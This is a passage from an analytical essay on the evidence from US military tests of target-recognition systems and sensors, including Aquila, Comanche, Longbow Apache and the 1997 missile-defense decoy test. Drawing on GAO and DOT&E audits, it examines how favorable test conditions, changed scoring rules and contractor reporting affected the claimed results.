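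The planned conditions were also easy. An Army study of May 1980 called them "benign" and suggested further tests in a realistic environment. Another study, for the Army's missile command, found that the seekers would not face representative terrain, climate or countermeasures. The former head of the Defense Department's own committee on seekers had the same concern. These objections came from people inside the military who knew the technology, so they are hard to dismiss as uninformed. They concern how easy the test was and give no sign that DARPA misreported anything.

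GAO's deadline left no time for a formal reply, so the auditors discussed a draft with senior officials and included their views. The officials thought the permanent program office GAO wanted was premature. There was less disagreement about testing, since the Pentagon and the Army were already discussing a delay of about two years before full-scale development, which GAO thought would leave time to test the riskiest parts. Officials also said a lack of money had kept them from starting various tests and analyses of the system's effectiveness.

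DARPA then flew demonstrations at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. In the best-remembered success there, in 1982, five submunitions hit five tanks. The tanks stood still in a pattern, although DARPA had conceived the weapon for attacking moving columns. Five hits in five independent trials support a hit rate of at least 55 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That lower bound would drop if the submunitions came from one missile and so shared its aim.

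The hits showed that a seeker could pick out a tank on open ground and guide a submunition into it, which had been uncertain in 1981. They could not answer the auditors' questions about trucks, weather and countermeasures. Assault Breaker never entered service as a single system, so no operational test answered those questions either.

### Aquila's crews at Fort Hood

Aquila was a small remotely piloted aircraft with a television camera. It had no recognition software, so soldiers in a ground station searched the video for targets and directed artillery at what they found. The case is therefore evidence about test conditions and scoring, not about algorithms.

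The Army's operational test agency flew Aquila at Fort Hood, Texas, from November 1986 to March 1987. GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1987) reported that only 7 of the 105 flights in the recorded phase succeeded at every stage, from on-time launch to recovery. The search for targets went badly. The upper half of the table counts groups of three or more armored vehicles, and the lower half counts individual stationary targets.

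| Targets | Presented | Found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving groups | 428 | 97 | 22.7% |
| Stationary groups | 1,139 | 140 | 12.3% |
| All groups | 1,567 | 237 | 15.1% |
| Stationary targets without camouflage | 766 | 169 | 22.1% |
| Stationary targets camouflaged with vegetation | 1,800 | 202 | 11.2% |
| Stationary targets under netting | 709 | 70 | 9.9% |

The Army had wanted the crews to find at least 30 percent of the stationary groups and about half of the moving ones. Chance can't explain the shortfall. Even if results for the 15 or so groups on each flight were correlated at 0.5, the 95 percent interval around the overall rate would be only 11 to 21 percent.

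Camouflage roughly halved the detection rate. Vegetation accounted for most of the drop, and the further drop under netting is small enough to be chance. The comparison wasn't controlled, since the camouflaged vehicles may also have stood in less exposed places, but it gives a rough idea of how much the choice of targets matters. The crews found 13.5 percent of all the individual stationary targets. If none had been camouflaged, they might have found about 22 percent with the same camera.

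But the crews missed 78 percent of the vehicles that had no camouflage, so camouflage was not the main problem. Part of the cause was technical, since the camera could not see through smoke or cloud and the aircraft's jam-resistant radio link degraded the picture. Test officials compared searching with Aquila to looking over the countryside through a soda straw. With so narrow a view, the result depends heavily on where the operator points the camera.

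Fort Hood was also easier to search than central Europe, the hilly, heavily forested region for which the Army designed Aquila. Fort Hood has rolling ground with few trees. The Army's test agency thought the difference negligible, but GAO disagreed because Aquila could not keep tracking a vehicle that moved behind trees. Range safety rules normally required a cloud ceiling of at least 3,200 feet, although the aircraft could work under a ceiling of 1,000 feet. The flights were shorter than they would be in a war, which left more time over the targets. Four people usually worked in a ground station designed for three, and the detection rates did not account for enemy air defenses. All of this suggests that 15.1 percent was, if anything, too high for Europe.

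### Changing the score without changing Aquila

The Army's test agency proposed a new scoring rule for ordinary artillery. Under the original rule, a volley succeeded if its average point of impact fell within 50 meters of the target, and 39 percent of the missions against stationary targets passed. The agency argued that one accurate shell can disable a target, so a volley should count if any round landed within 50 meters. That raised the success rate to 78 percent, close to the required 85. The argument is reasonable, but a reader who saw only the 78 percent would not know that the new rule had doubled the rate. The agency also excluded delays caused by earlier failed missions, which raised the number of successful launches from 36 to 53 of 105.

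The Army had eased the target test before the flights began. Its requirements document called for crews to detect, recognize and identify single targets. In the test, they had to detect, recognize and locate, but not identify, groups of at least three. Defense officials said that the document contained only technical thresholds, which they had never intended as criteria for an operational test. GAO pointed out that the document's stated scope covered both technical thresholds and operational criteria. No one had calculated the combined effect of the separate criteria. A system that exactly met those for launch, flight, detection and artillery fire would complete 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.85, or about 14 percent, of its missions against stationary targets.

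The contractor took part in scoring Aquila's breakdowns. GAO's auditors attended three of the five conferences at which Army officials decided whether a failure counted against the system. At one, the contractor's representative argued that two failed launches should not count as mission failures because a backup aircraft could have flown instead, and the officials agreed. The representative did not mention that in one case the crew had tried the backup and found it unserviceable. The Defense Department replied that the contractor had no vote and so could not have had undue influence, but a person without a vote can still change the outcome by supplying the only account of what happened. These disputes affected Aquila's reliability scores, but there is no sign that they changed the count of targets found.

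The department accepted that the concerns in GAO's main findings were valid, and it postponed the production decision. But it called the tone "unduly harsh" and blamed much of the poor performance on soldiers who had not learned how to use the system. It wrote that Aquila had great potential "once we learn how to use it." There was some evidence for this, since test officials also believed that the crews would have found more targets with better camera angles and more methodical searching. GAO conceded that training would help, but thought that the problems with launches, detection and survival came more from the system than from its operators.

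The Fort Hood results can't settle this disagreement, because every crew had the same camera and much the same training. Repeating the search under the same conditions with better-trained crews would have been a good way to settle it. The Army planned a retest with better-trained crews, but with smaller search areas, no camouflage and the camera on a piloted airplane. The operational test agency would not run the test. A higher detection rate could then have come from better training, easier targets or less ground to cover.

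An analyst could have removed the effect of camouflage by comparing the new rate with the 22.1 percent from Fort Hood. The smaller search areas are harder to judge, because one lesson from Fort Hood was that commanders should limit the area each crew searches. The Army could therefore justify the smaller areas as a better way of using Aquila, but only if commanders in a war would know roughly where to look. The Army never fielded Aquila.

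### Comanche in known terrain

Comanche was a stealthy scout and attack helicopter that the Army began developing in 1983. Its software was meant to do much of what Aquila's operators had done by eye. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *RAH-66 Comanche avionics taps into commercial, mil-spec electronics components* described a system that would automatically scan the battlefield and rank targets before the enemy knew the helicopter was there. The U.S. Army's requirements document called for missions by day and night, in adverse weather, through battlefield smoke and in extreme environments.

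The Army demonstrated the target acquisition system in the laboratory before choosing a contractor in 1991. GAO's *Comanche Helicopter* (1992) listed the software for detecting and classifying targets among the program's technical risks. Parts of the software did not exist yet, and it "could produce excessive false alarm rates." GAO got this warning from Defense Department and Army officials, who rated the risk as medium. That rating generally meant that a technology had shown some of its expected capability, but not as part of a complete system.

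GAO did not receive the department's written response to *Comanche Helicopter* (1992) until September 1995, more than three years after the report. Somebody had misplaced the original response, according to the report's follow-up record. The department accepted some recommendations and rejected others, including one to reconsider whether the Army needed the helicopter as designed. Because none of the five recommendations dealt specifically with false alarms, the department did not have to address the issue in its response.

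Later audits were mostly about when the Army would test the complete system. GAO's *Comanche Helicopter* (1995) found that the Army planned to begin production about nine months before operational testing. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (1999), the helicopter's infrared sensor still posed a moderate to high risk and had not flown on a Comanche prototype. The Army did not plan to demonstrate all the sensors, weapons and electronics together until December 2006, about four months after the planned end of initial operational testing and in the same month as the decision on full-rate production. The department considered its handling of these risks "prudent and appropriate."

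By the time of GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (2001), the Army's night vision laboratory had proved the infrared sensor on a Black Hawk helicopter. This was progress, but it did not show how the sensor would work with Comanche's own targeting and navigation systems. The head of the Pentagon's operational test office doubted that anyone could predict how the whole system would perform from tests of its parts. This time the department partly agreed with GAO. It acknowledged the risks and said it was considering whether to postpone some requirements.

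The operational test office, DOT&E, gave the only published assessment of the recognition software itself. DOT&E's *Comanche (RAH-66)*, from its annual report for fiscal 2003, called the algorithm's performance in laboratory tests "outstanding" in known terrain, but added that "in environments with complex thermal and spatial clutter, performance can be degraded." It also listed the algorithm's performance among the remaining technical challenges. The program office had proposed engineering solutions, but nobody would know whether they worked until developmental testing began in fiscal 2005.

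DOT&E did not define "known terrain," which could mean ground that appeared in the training images or simply ground whose features the testers had recorded. Known ground can also be cluttered, since a familiar forest can be full of sun-warmed rocks that look like engines in a thermal image. The decline may therefore have come from unfamiliar scenes, harder ones or both, so the passage does not prove that the software worked only on familiar ground.

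DOT&E also gave no detection rate, false alarm rate or measure of the decline. "Can be degraded" could mean a loss of five percentage points or fifty. Still, the finding fits the 1992 concern about false alarms, because clutter causes them. It also shows that DOT&E did not treat the laboratory result as a forecast of combat performance.

The Army canceled Comanche in February 2004, before the developmental testing planned for the following fiscal year, so its target recognition software was never used in an operational test. The cancellation is poor evidence against the software, because audits throughout the program had found rising costs and slipping schedules. The estimated cost of one helicopter had almost tripled between 1985 and 1995.

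### Longbow Apache's operational test

Longbow is a radar mounted above the rotor of the Apache attack helicopter. The crew hides behind a hill or a line of trees and rises just far enough for the radar to scan the ground. According to GAO, the crew then drops back under cover and can pass the target data to another Apache. The radar software sorts targets into a few broad classes, such as tracked vehicles, wheeled vehicles and air defense units. Unlike the software in the academic MSTAR tests, it does not have to distinguish a T-72 tank from a T-62. DOT&E describes the accompanying missile as "fire-and-forget" because it has its own radar seeker, so the crew does not have to guide it after launch.

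GAO's *Longbow Apache Helicopter* (1995) reported that the Longbow radar had missed some targets and misidentified others in some earlier tests, and that engineers had found it difficult to write radar software for different terrains. The radar's performance against stationary targets was still a concern. A moving vehicle changes the frequency of its radar echo, which helps the software separate it from the ground, but a parked one does not. In other tests, the missile had done less well than the Army wanted against targets protected by several countermeasures at once, such as smoke and jammers.

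The operational test took place at two California sites in 1995. Crews fired at targets at China Lake in January and February. In March, at Fort Hunter Liggett, a company with Longbow Apaches and a company with the older AH-64A each flew missions against a battalion-sized enemy with strong air defenses. A computer system scored hits and removed casualties from the exercise. DOT&E's *AH-64D Longbow Apache*, from fiscal 1997, concluded that the new helicopter was substantially more effective. During the gunnery phase, Longbow crews engaged targets through obscurants that had kept the older model from attacking at all.

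According to early figures from FlightGlobal, the exercise "destroyed" about 30 of the older helicopters and five Longbows, and helicopters with the radar destroyed more than four and a half times as many enemy targets. Heavy rain at China Lake delayed part of the testing, so the weather was not always fair.

Using the older Apache for comparison was a strength of this test. Assault Breaker's demonstrations and Comanche's laboratory tests had no such baseline. An easy range helps both Apache models, so it can't by itself explain why one did so much better. It could still have exaggerated the difference if it suited the radar better than the older sensors. Open ground, for example, gives a radar a clear view of vehicles that trees might hide elsewhere.

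The comparison also does not isolate the recognition software, because Longbow crews had a new missile, a new cockpit and better communications and navigation equipment as well as the radar. A crew that can fire and then hide immediately will survive longer even if the classifier often mistakes a truck for a tank. DOT&E's summary gives no false alarm rate, no rate of correct classification and no result for confusers. The test is therefore good evidence that the weapon was useful, but only indirect evidence that the software classified vehicles correctly.

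Officials disagreed about how well the test had gone. According to GAO, the program manager said Longbow performed so well that the Army could finish early. A Defense Department official overseeing developmental tests was dissatisfied, because the tests of multiple countermeasures might never be completed and nobody had combined the results for the missile, radar and aircraft. An operational testing official thought the results were generally good, though perhaps not as good as the manager believed. The results were classified and still under analysis when GAO published its audit in August 1995.

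The department approved full-rate production of the aircraft and radar that October but required more tests of one firing technique. At Fort Hunter Liggett, crews had often overridden the automatic settings and fired from behind cover. DOT&E thought this could greatly improve their chances of survival, but the developers' tests had not covered it and nobody had tried it with live missiles. An operational test with ordinary crews showed how soldiers would use the weapon, which a test of the software on stored images could not have done.

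GAO's *Longbow Apache Fire Control Radar* (1997) later disclosed that the radar's transmitter did not work properly in the cold without costly and time-consuming integration work. This hardware fault limits a recognition claim just as poor software does, because a detection rate measured in California does not apply in winter if the radar fails to transmit.

DOT&E's 2004 assessment, *AH-64D Longbow Apache*, said that recent deployments had confirmed the helicopter's effectiveness against ground targets and its ability to survive small-arms fire. Like the earlier verdict, this one covers the whole helicopter. Crews in combat can use other sensors before they fire, so a successful mission does not show that the radar labeled the target correctly.

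The makers' announcements are even less specific about recognition. Defence Online reported in 2019 that the joint venture of Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin that builds the radar had announced that an updated version successfully completed a follow-on Army test. The joint venture said the radar's detection range had doubled and that it was better at detecting drones. The range claim may well be true, but without a false alarm rate it is hard to judge how useful the longer range was to a crew. A longer range also brings more ground and more clutter into view.

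The government's account of the same period included failures. DOT&E's *AH-64E Apache*, from fiscal 2019, said that developmental tests in 2018 had revealed deficiencies in several subsystems of the latest Apache, including the fire control radar. DOT&E had already reported that the program office had found fixes for most of the problems and begun retesting. The company's announcement and the test office's reports can both be accurate, but a buyer who read only the announcement would not learn that the radar had needed repairs.

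### Narrow aims and repeated development

Dougherty's 2005 review attributed the success of the few fielded recognizers to narrow aims and repeated cycles of development. The first factor fits Longbow fairly well, because its software chooses among a few broad classes and a crew decides whether to fire.

In other ways Longbow's task was broad. The radar had to find both moving and parked vehicles, in bad weather and on any terrain where the Army might fight. GAO reported early problems with stationary targets and different terrains, which were the broadest parts of the task. Comanche's software also had a limited role, which was to suggest targets to a crew. Narrow aims alone therefore can't explain why the Army fielded Longbow and not Comanche.

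There is good evidence that Longbow was tested repeatedly. An early GAO report noted that the Army planned frequent tests, which would be more complete than the operational tests of the original Apache, some of whose reliability problems came from rushed development. Proof-of-principle tests and later trials revealed the radar's weaknesses before the 1995 operational test. Testing continued after Longbow entered service, and DOT&E reported that a later model, the AH-64E, had four years of developmental testing before its 2012 operational test. DOT&E also reported that this model was then improved in stages, with further operational testing in 2014 and another round planned for 2017.

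Comanche spent even longer in development, about 20 years, and the Army restructured the program six times. Longbow's engineers repeatedly tested a working radar on a helicopter and fixed what went wrong, whereas the Army left most testing of the complete Comanche system for the last years of development and canceled the program before then. A long development seems to help only if it includes tests that can expose faults and time to fix them.

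Two helicopters are too few to prove this, especially since Comanche's cost might have ended the program even if its software had been perfect. The published tests also don't show whether Longbow's classifier improved from one round to the next. Showing that would require error rates measured on comparable targets before and after each change. Success also leads to repeated development, because an army keeps testing and upgrading a radar it already owns. The 2018 repairs, for example, can't help explain why the Army bought the radar in 1995.

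## The contractor's claims about the 1997 missile defense sensor test

Outsiders can rarely check whether a company has misreported a test, because they don't see the records. A missile defense test in June 1997 is a partial exception. The disputed claim was that an infrared sensor from Boeing and software from its subcontractor TRW had distinguished a mock warhead from decoys in space. An engineer sued TRW, a physicist alleged fraud, and members of Congress asked GAO to investigate. GAO published two audits on the same day in February 2002, both with the main title *Missile Defense*. GAO-02-124 covers the physicist's criticisms, and GAO-02-125 covers the engineer's allegations.

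### Nine objects above the atmosphere

The Pentagon wanted to destroy ballistic missile warheads by ramming them in space with a small craft called a kill vehicle. An attacker can release decoys, such as balloons, along with the warhead. A light balloon travels as fast as a heavy warhead in space because there is no air to slow it down, so the kill vehicle can't tell them apart by speed. Boeing's sensor instead measured the infrared radiation from each object.

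In the test, Integrated Flight Test 1A, a rocket carried the sensor past a mock warhead and eight decoys, with no attempt to hit any of them. The program office originally planned to use the same objects in the first two intercept tests but then removed most of them.

| Object | Sensor test, 1997 | Original plan for each of the first two intercept tests | Used in each of those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
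| Mock warhead | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium rigid replicas of the warhead | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Small replica released from a canister | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Small balloons released from canisters | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Medium balloons | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Large balloon | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 2 |

The sensor converted the radiation into electrical signals and transmitted them to the ground. After the flight, a Boeing engineer tracked the objects by hand because the automatic tracking software wasn't ready. TRW's software then extracted features from each object's signal and compared them with the features that TRW expected each type of object to show at that moment in the flight. TRW had derived these expectations from 1,000 simulations. The software then ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead, and TRW reported that the mock warhead ranked first.

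That is one correct choice among nine objects, which a guess would get right 11 percent of the time. One success in one trial shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the success rate is at least 5 percent. In CBS News' *A Far-Off Dream?*, the engineer, Nira Schwartz, said that TRW had earlier reported to the government a 99.9 percent probability of picking out the warhead. Confirming that figure with the same confidence by flights alone would take 2,995 successes without a failure. The Pentagon knew it couldn't afford nearly that many flights. According to GAO, the Pentagon expected contractors to demonstrate the required precision in simulations and to use flights to check that the simulations were reliable.

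### A warm sensor

Infrared detectors must be very cold, because heat adds noise to their signals. An obstruction in the flow of cooling gas kept Boeing's detectors at temperatures 20 to 30 percent higher than intended. GAO hired experts from Utah State University, who found that the heat reduced the sensor's detection range by about 7 percent and made its measurements less precise, especially in one of its two wavelength bands. They considered the design sound and the loss of performance less than extreme. But they did not assess how the heat affected the software's ability to tell objects apart, which depends on accurate measurements. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had separately found large errors in the sensor's measurements.

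The sensor also produced false alarms at more than 200 times Boeing's own limit, mainly because of a noisy power supply. That many false alarms could have overwhelmed the tracking software in an automatic system. In this test, the engineer had already separated the objects from the noise by tracking them by hand, much as an academic test on radar images gives the software an image known to contain one vehicle.

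Boeing and TRW reported that the sensor had exceeded its required acquisition range, the distance at which it first detects the objects. But Boeing's specification called for the sensor to meet its targets for range, detection probability and false alarm rate at the same time. The false alarm rate was far over the limit, and Boeing's chief scientist told GAO that the flight was too short to measure the detection probability accurately. The test therefore couldn't show whether the sensor met the requirement.

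### What the contractors reported and when

| Date | Main contents |
|---|---|
| August 13, 1997 (briefing) | The sensor detected the objects, and the software distinguished the mock warhead from the decoys |
| August 22, 1997 (report) | "Excellent" sensor performance; also the cooling failure, the noisy power supply, the false alarms and some lost data |
| December 11, 1997 (briefing) | Lower detection probability than expected; inconsistent calibration during the flight; low software confidence for two objects; one object's rank rose near the end |
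| April 1, 1998 (addendum) | The software analysis used only about one-third of the target signals; a module meant to fill gaps in the signals had failed |

GAO concluded that these documents together gave the project office enough information to understand the key results and limitations. This counts against the charge that the contractors concealed the problems from the office, but the last document came about nine months after the flight, in response to questions from the project office, its technical adviser Nichols Research, and the Pentagon's criminal investigators. Officials from the office and Nichols said that the contractors had told them about all the problems in late August 1997, but nobody could produce a record of the conversation.

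The wording was a problem even where the facts were disclosed. Boeing defended "excellent" by saying that it knew of no other sensor that could have produced useful data at such temperatures. That may be true, but it only describes how well the sensor coped with a fault. GAO warned that undefined terms like this made misunderstandings more likely. The project office's deputy manager said that the office had not told others in the Defense Department about the problems it had heard about orally. An official who saw only the August 13 briefing would have learned that the software had found the warhead, but not that the sensor had been too warm.

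### The signals left out

Most of the signals that TRW did not analyze came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating and signals were dropping out. After a gap in the data, the software would have stopped tracking the objects and started again, so Boeing concentrated on signals recorded after the temperature had settled. The contractors also left out the corresponding part of the reference data, which was reasonable because the software compares each signal with the one expected at the same moment.

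The missing seconds at the end are harder to explain. Schwartz alleged that TRW excluded them because the software was choosing a decoy during them. A government engineering panel accepted that TRW had stopped using the data when objects began to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that TRW had stopped several seconds earlier. Boeing told GAO that the data were excluded because the signals had begun to streak as the sensor flew past the objects, which would not happen to a kill vehicle flying straight toward them. GAO could not confirm that TRW had used all the signals without streaks.

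The contractors' April addendum included several more seconds of the flight, during which the software raised the rank of one decoy but kept the mock warhead first. Because part of the flight was still missing, GAO couldn't determine whether another object might have ranked first. TRW said that a newer version of its software had analyzed an expanded set of signals and again chosen the warhead, but GAO found no such analysis in the August 22 report.

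By December, TRW had also changed the model that generated its reference data. With the new reference data, the software gave the mock warhead more weight and selected it. Correcting a model after a flight is ordinary engineering, and the contractors were preparing for the next test. But this result probably came from the 1997 signals. If so, it is weaker evidence than a success on new signals, because TRW already knew which object was the mock warhead and which decoy had caused problems.

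### Two reviews that used TRW's assumptions

Nichols Research installed TRW's software on its own computer, checked the code line by line and ran 48 simulated attacks, 13 of which TRW had supplied. The software met Boeing's requirement in 45 of them. According to GAO, however, Nichols gave the software reference data in every case that exactly described the features the warhead and decoys would show. The simulated decoys were also simpler than those in the 1997 flight, because the Pentagon expected only simple threats from "nations of concern" before 2010. The 45 successes are therefore closer to an upper limit on the software's performance than to a forecast.

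Nichols did not run the software on the signals from the flight, citing limited resources. It already had the raw signals and a verified copy of the software, and its engineers told GAO that the work would take two weeks once they had the remaining information. Ghoshroy (2005), a letter to Congress from the lead technical analyst on the audits, estimated the cost at no more than $50,000, compared with $100 million for the flight. According to the letter, a Pentagon official declined to pay for the work, and GAO did not hire Nichols to do it either.

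A criminal investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the program office asked for a second review from the Phase One Engineering Team, a standing advisory group. Its five scientists came from Lincoln Laboratory, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Aerospace Corporation. They wrote their own version of the software's main functions and ran it on the signals that Boeing and TRW had processed, about one-third of the total. For reference data they used 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. Their results were essentially the same as TRW's.

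In January 1999, the panel reported that the software was well designed and worked properly, but that the module for filling gaps in the signals could make the results worse and only a few of the features TRW had proposed were usable. The panel also called the software fragile because it was unlikely to work well if the reference data did not closely match the signals from the real objects.

The panel's calculation is good evidence that TRW accurately reported what its software did with these inputs. It can't show whether the inputs were right, and GAO concluded that the panel had neither proved nor disproved TRW's claim. A panel member replied that Schwartz had not accused the contractors of tampering with the raw data or using inappropriate reference data, so the panel had no reason to start from scratch. Officials at the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society told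 GAO they considered the panel's members insiders who were unlikely to be very critical of the program.

### If the objects deploy as expected

The panel predicted that TRW's software would select the right object in the next test, even in the hardest scenario under consideration, if all the objects deployed as expected. It had good reason to be confident, because Boeing's sensor had already viewed the proposed objects in 1997 and those measurements would help TRW build better reference data. The prediction was about familiar objects, as in a ground test that reuses vehicles from the training data.

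In the 1997 flight, one medium balloon inflated only partially and ended up out of position, and the small replica moved differently than expected. Boeing and TRW noted in a December 1997 study that the medium balloons had failed to deploy as expected in other tests too. These problems occurred even though the program had chosen the decoys itself and knew what they were supposed to do, and it would know much less about an enemy's decoys.

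The effect of the condition is easy to see with a formula. If *q* is the chance that the reference data match the real objects,

chance of choosing the warhead = *q* × (rate with a match) + (1 − *q*) × (rate without a match).

Suppose the software is right 99 percent of the time when there is a match and does no better than guessing among nine objects when there isn't. Its overall success rate is 99 percent if a match is certain, but 55 percent if the chance of a match is 50 percent. The panel forecast the success rate with a match but did not estimate *q*, the probability of a match, for a real attack.

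An attacker can try to reduce both *q* and the rate without a match. Changing the warhead's surface or making it tumble differently would alter its signal. A decoy that resembled the expected warhead more closely than the real one did could push the software's success rate below that of guessing. The software always ranks one object first, so the kill vehicle would have a target even if every object were unfamiliar.

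Telling warheads from decoys may still be possible. Mike Munn, a former chief scientist for missile defense programs at Lockheed, told GAO that the two probably do differ in the infrared in space, but that engineers might not fully understand the differences or be able to predict them. Software that relies on reference data needs those predictions, and the panel warned that very good knowledge of the targets might not always be available.

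### From eight decoys to one

Boeing's kill vehicle never flew in an intercept test, so nobody found out whether the panel's forecast was right. Raytheon's vehicle flew instead, in October 1999, January 2000 and July 2000, each time against the mock warhead and one large balloon.

Theodore Postol, the MIT physicist whose criticisms prompted GAO-02-124, alleged that the program office had cut the decoys to hide the system's weakness. The office said it cut them because an independent panel had reported in February 1998 that hitting a warhead at all was so difficult that early tests should not complicate the task. The panel, chaired by Larry Welch, a former Air Force chief of staff, wanted no decoys in the first tests, but the program manager decided to keep one.

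The record shows internal disagreement over cutting the target set, which doesn't fit a simple cover-up. Raytheon was confident that its vehicle could handle the full set and wanted to keep it, partly to avoid changing its software. One senior program official also objected to the cut because the system needed a more complete test. Boeing and TRW recommended a warhead and three balloons, partly because objects might not deploy as expected. The engineering panel's forecast depended on the objects deploying as expected.

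Starting with an easy target made sense for learning whether a kill vehicle could hit anything, but the early intercepts provided little evidence that the system could tell warheads from decoys. A vehicle that guessed between the warhead and the remaining balloon would pick the warhead half the time, and Postol argued that the balloon was easy to recognize as a decoy. One program official told GAO that the office was not concerned about discrimination at that stage.

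### The lawsuit and the investigations

Schwartz's first allegation concerned a planned addition to TRW's software, the Extended Kalman Filter Feature Extractor. TRW hired her in September 1995, and in February 1996 she told the company that the filter could not extract the features it was supposed to. TRW fired her in March. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf. TRW removed the filter that October, eight months before the flight, saying that the kill vehicle's computer could not support it. Schwartz later added claims about the rest of the software and the flight test.

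In 1996, Nichols found that the filter was unlikely to help and worked only with extensive advance knowledge. In 1998, after learning more about TRW's design, Nichols found that the filter could perform well against near-term threats, but still expected problems if the targets were not well defined.

Schwartz told CBS News that her tests had confirmed only a tenth of the performance TRW reported. TRW rejected all her assertions and said that she had spent only 40 hours on the project. Roy Danchick, a mathematician who had worked at TRW for 16 years, supported her. So did a Pentagon criminal investigator, who concluded that the technology could not work and that TRW had knowingly covered up its failure.

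The Justice Department decided in March 1999 not to join the lawsuit. It relied mainly on the reviews by Nichols and the engineering panel, neither of which had verified the disputed claim from the raw flight data. It also considered a letter from the Army command that managed the contract. The command did not regard the bills for TRW's work as false claims and noted that this type of research contract required only the contractor's "best efforts". Because a company can make its best efforts and still produce software that doesn't work, the decision is weak evidence about whether the software could recognize a warhead. According to Fox News' *GAO*, a Pentagon spokesman later said that the department agreed with the FBI's finding that the dispute was a scientific disagreement. TRW described the FBI's conclusion as an exoneration. Schwartz continued the suit alone, and it was still pending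 when GAO published its audits.

### What people read into the audits

GAO found that the sensor had malfunctioned, that TRW had used about one-third of the signals, and that nobody had independently verified the claim of success. It did not find that the software had failed to distinguish the warhead. But the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* reported that the test showed the kill vehicle "couldn't distinguish" the warhead from decoys, and Fox News made a similar statement. *Ensuring Scientific Integrity in Weapons Systems Development*, from Postol's MIT Science, Technology and Global Security Working Group, went further, saying that GAO reports had confirmed his suspicions about falsified results.

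TRW also claimed too much when it said GAO had found that the company "neither withheld or manipulated key data". GAO (2006) said it had deliberately avoided ruling on whether anyone had made false claims, because a court was considering that question. It also said it had seen no concrete evidence of intentional concealment.

Ghoshroy accused GAO of softening its findings to protect the contractors. He objected that Congress had asked whether anyone had falsified or covered up data, but GAO had instead examined whether the contractors had disclosed the key results. He also doubted that the undocumented August conversation had taken place. GAO replied that three internal reviews had not substantiated his allegations and that he had signed off on the report. His charge of a cover-up remains unproven, but he was right that the change of question mattered, because contractors can disclose every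 problem with a test and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Government Executive's *University investigates possible missile defense study cover-up* (2003) reported that MIT was looking into allegations that Lincoln Laboratory had covered up evidence against the system in the engineering panel's review.

### An experiment or a basis for a contract

The program office said in its defense that people were expecting too much from an early experiment. Officials said the flight was meant to reduce risk in later tests, not to show that the sensor met performance requirements or to decide a contract award. They had added the assessment of TRW's software only shortly before launch.

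Later events support the point about the contract. By 1998, Boeing was managing the whole missile defense program and had to choose between its own kill vehicle and Raytheon's. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2003) found that Boeing chose Raytheon's late that year without a formal technical comparison, after members of Boeing's kill vehicle team misused a confidential Raytheon document. The Boeing manager who made the choice later said he had also worried about delays in the software for Boeing's vehicle, but no document from the time mentions this concern.

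In August 1997, however, Boeing and TRW still expected to compete for the work, so they had a commercial reason to present the flight favorably, whatever its official purpose. The cooling failure and incomplete data are excusable given the test's modest purpose, and such problems are common in early tests. But that purpose doesn't strengthen the evidence for the claim that the software distinguished the warhead.

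### From space to ground vehicles

The case can't be used to estimate how accurately software recognizes tanks. A sensor in space sees a few objects against an almost empty background, so there is no grass or tree line for the software to learn. Most of the false alarms in 1997 came from the sensor's own electronics. TRW's software also analyzed how each object's infrared signal changed over time, whereas ground systems usually work from a picture of the vehicle. An attacker designs decoys to deceive the sensor, while most of the trucks and tractors that confuse a ground system just happen to be there.

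The missile defense software is more comparable to template systems for ground vehicles in its dependence on reference data. Its targets appeared against an empty background, which rules out clutter, one of the main alternative explanations for poor performance. Government reviewers still expected the software to perform significantly worse if its information about the targets was wrong.

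## Reviews of weapons testing across many programs

Aquila, Comanche and the 1997 sensor flight are a few cases among hundreds of weapons programs. Favorable testing could be common, or it could be limited to the few programs that auditors happened to study. A 1988 audit gives the best public evidence on this because its auditors used a rule to pick programs, rather than choosing them by reputation.

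### Six systems out of ten

GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) responded to four members of Congress who had asked whether the operational tests that DOT&E oversaw were sound. GAO identified ten major conventional weapons that had come up for a decision on full production after April 1985, when DOT&E got its first permanent director, and on which DOT&E owed Congress a report in fiscal 1987. GAO had the staff and time to review six, and chose them by how recent they were and how many missions they shared.

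The six were Aquila; an Army scout helicopter; the conventional Tomahawk cruise missile; the air defense system of a new destroyer; the infrared Maverick missile; and LANTIRN, which helps pilots navigate and find targets at night. All six had to acquire targets, though the audit covered whole weapons and their crews, not just recognition software. GAO's criteria excluded one of the ten, the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which the Pentagon had canceled after spending more than a billion dollars. Its exclusion suggests that the auditors were not looking for a scandal.

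GAO counted a problem as significant if it could affect the verdict on whether the weapon was fit for combat.

| Significant problem | Systems affected |
|---|---|
| Equipment not under realistic stress | 6 of 6 |
| Crews not under realistic stress | 5 of 6 |
| Terrain or weather unlike the intended surroundings | 5 of 6 |
| Enemy forces weaker or less complete than expected | 5 of 5 |
| Unrealistic targets | 4 of 6 |
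| Untypical operators, mostly unusually skilled or experienced ones | 4 of 6 |
| Service's conclusions inconsistent with the evidence or missing caveats | 6 of 6 |

Some of the problems in these operational tests, which are supposed to be realistic, closely resemble the critics' complaints about target recognition. Some targets were hotter or slower than the enemy's would be, or more likely to stand still without camouflage. Some crews already knew the test range. In one test, somebody got the necessary weather data by telephoning the target area. Weapons meant for Europe were not tested in European terrain and weather, and some tests lacked the natural thermal clutter that causes false alarms.

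The analysis added to the bias. Testers removed valid data from some calculations and lowered some performance criteria after collecting the data. One service reported that its system had shown "vast superiority" over its competitors, although it had performed better in only two of the five missions compared.

GAO concluded that operational tests had tended to make weapons look better than they were likely to be in combat. The auditors based this judgment on the test conditions and did not compare the results with performance in a war. A count of problems also can't show whether a detection rate was two percentage points too high or forty. GAO accepted that limits of time, money and safety made some of the problems unavoidable, but saw no reason why the services couldn't report them fully.

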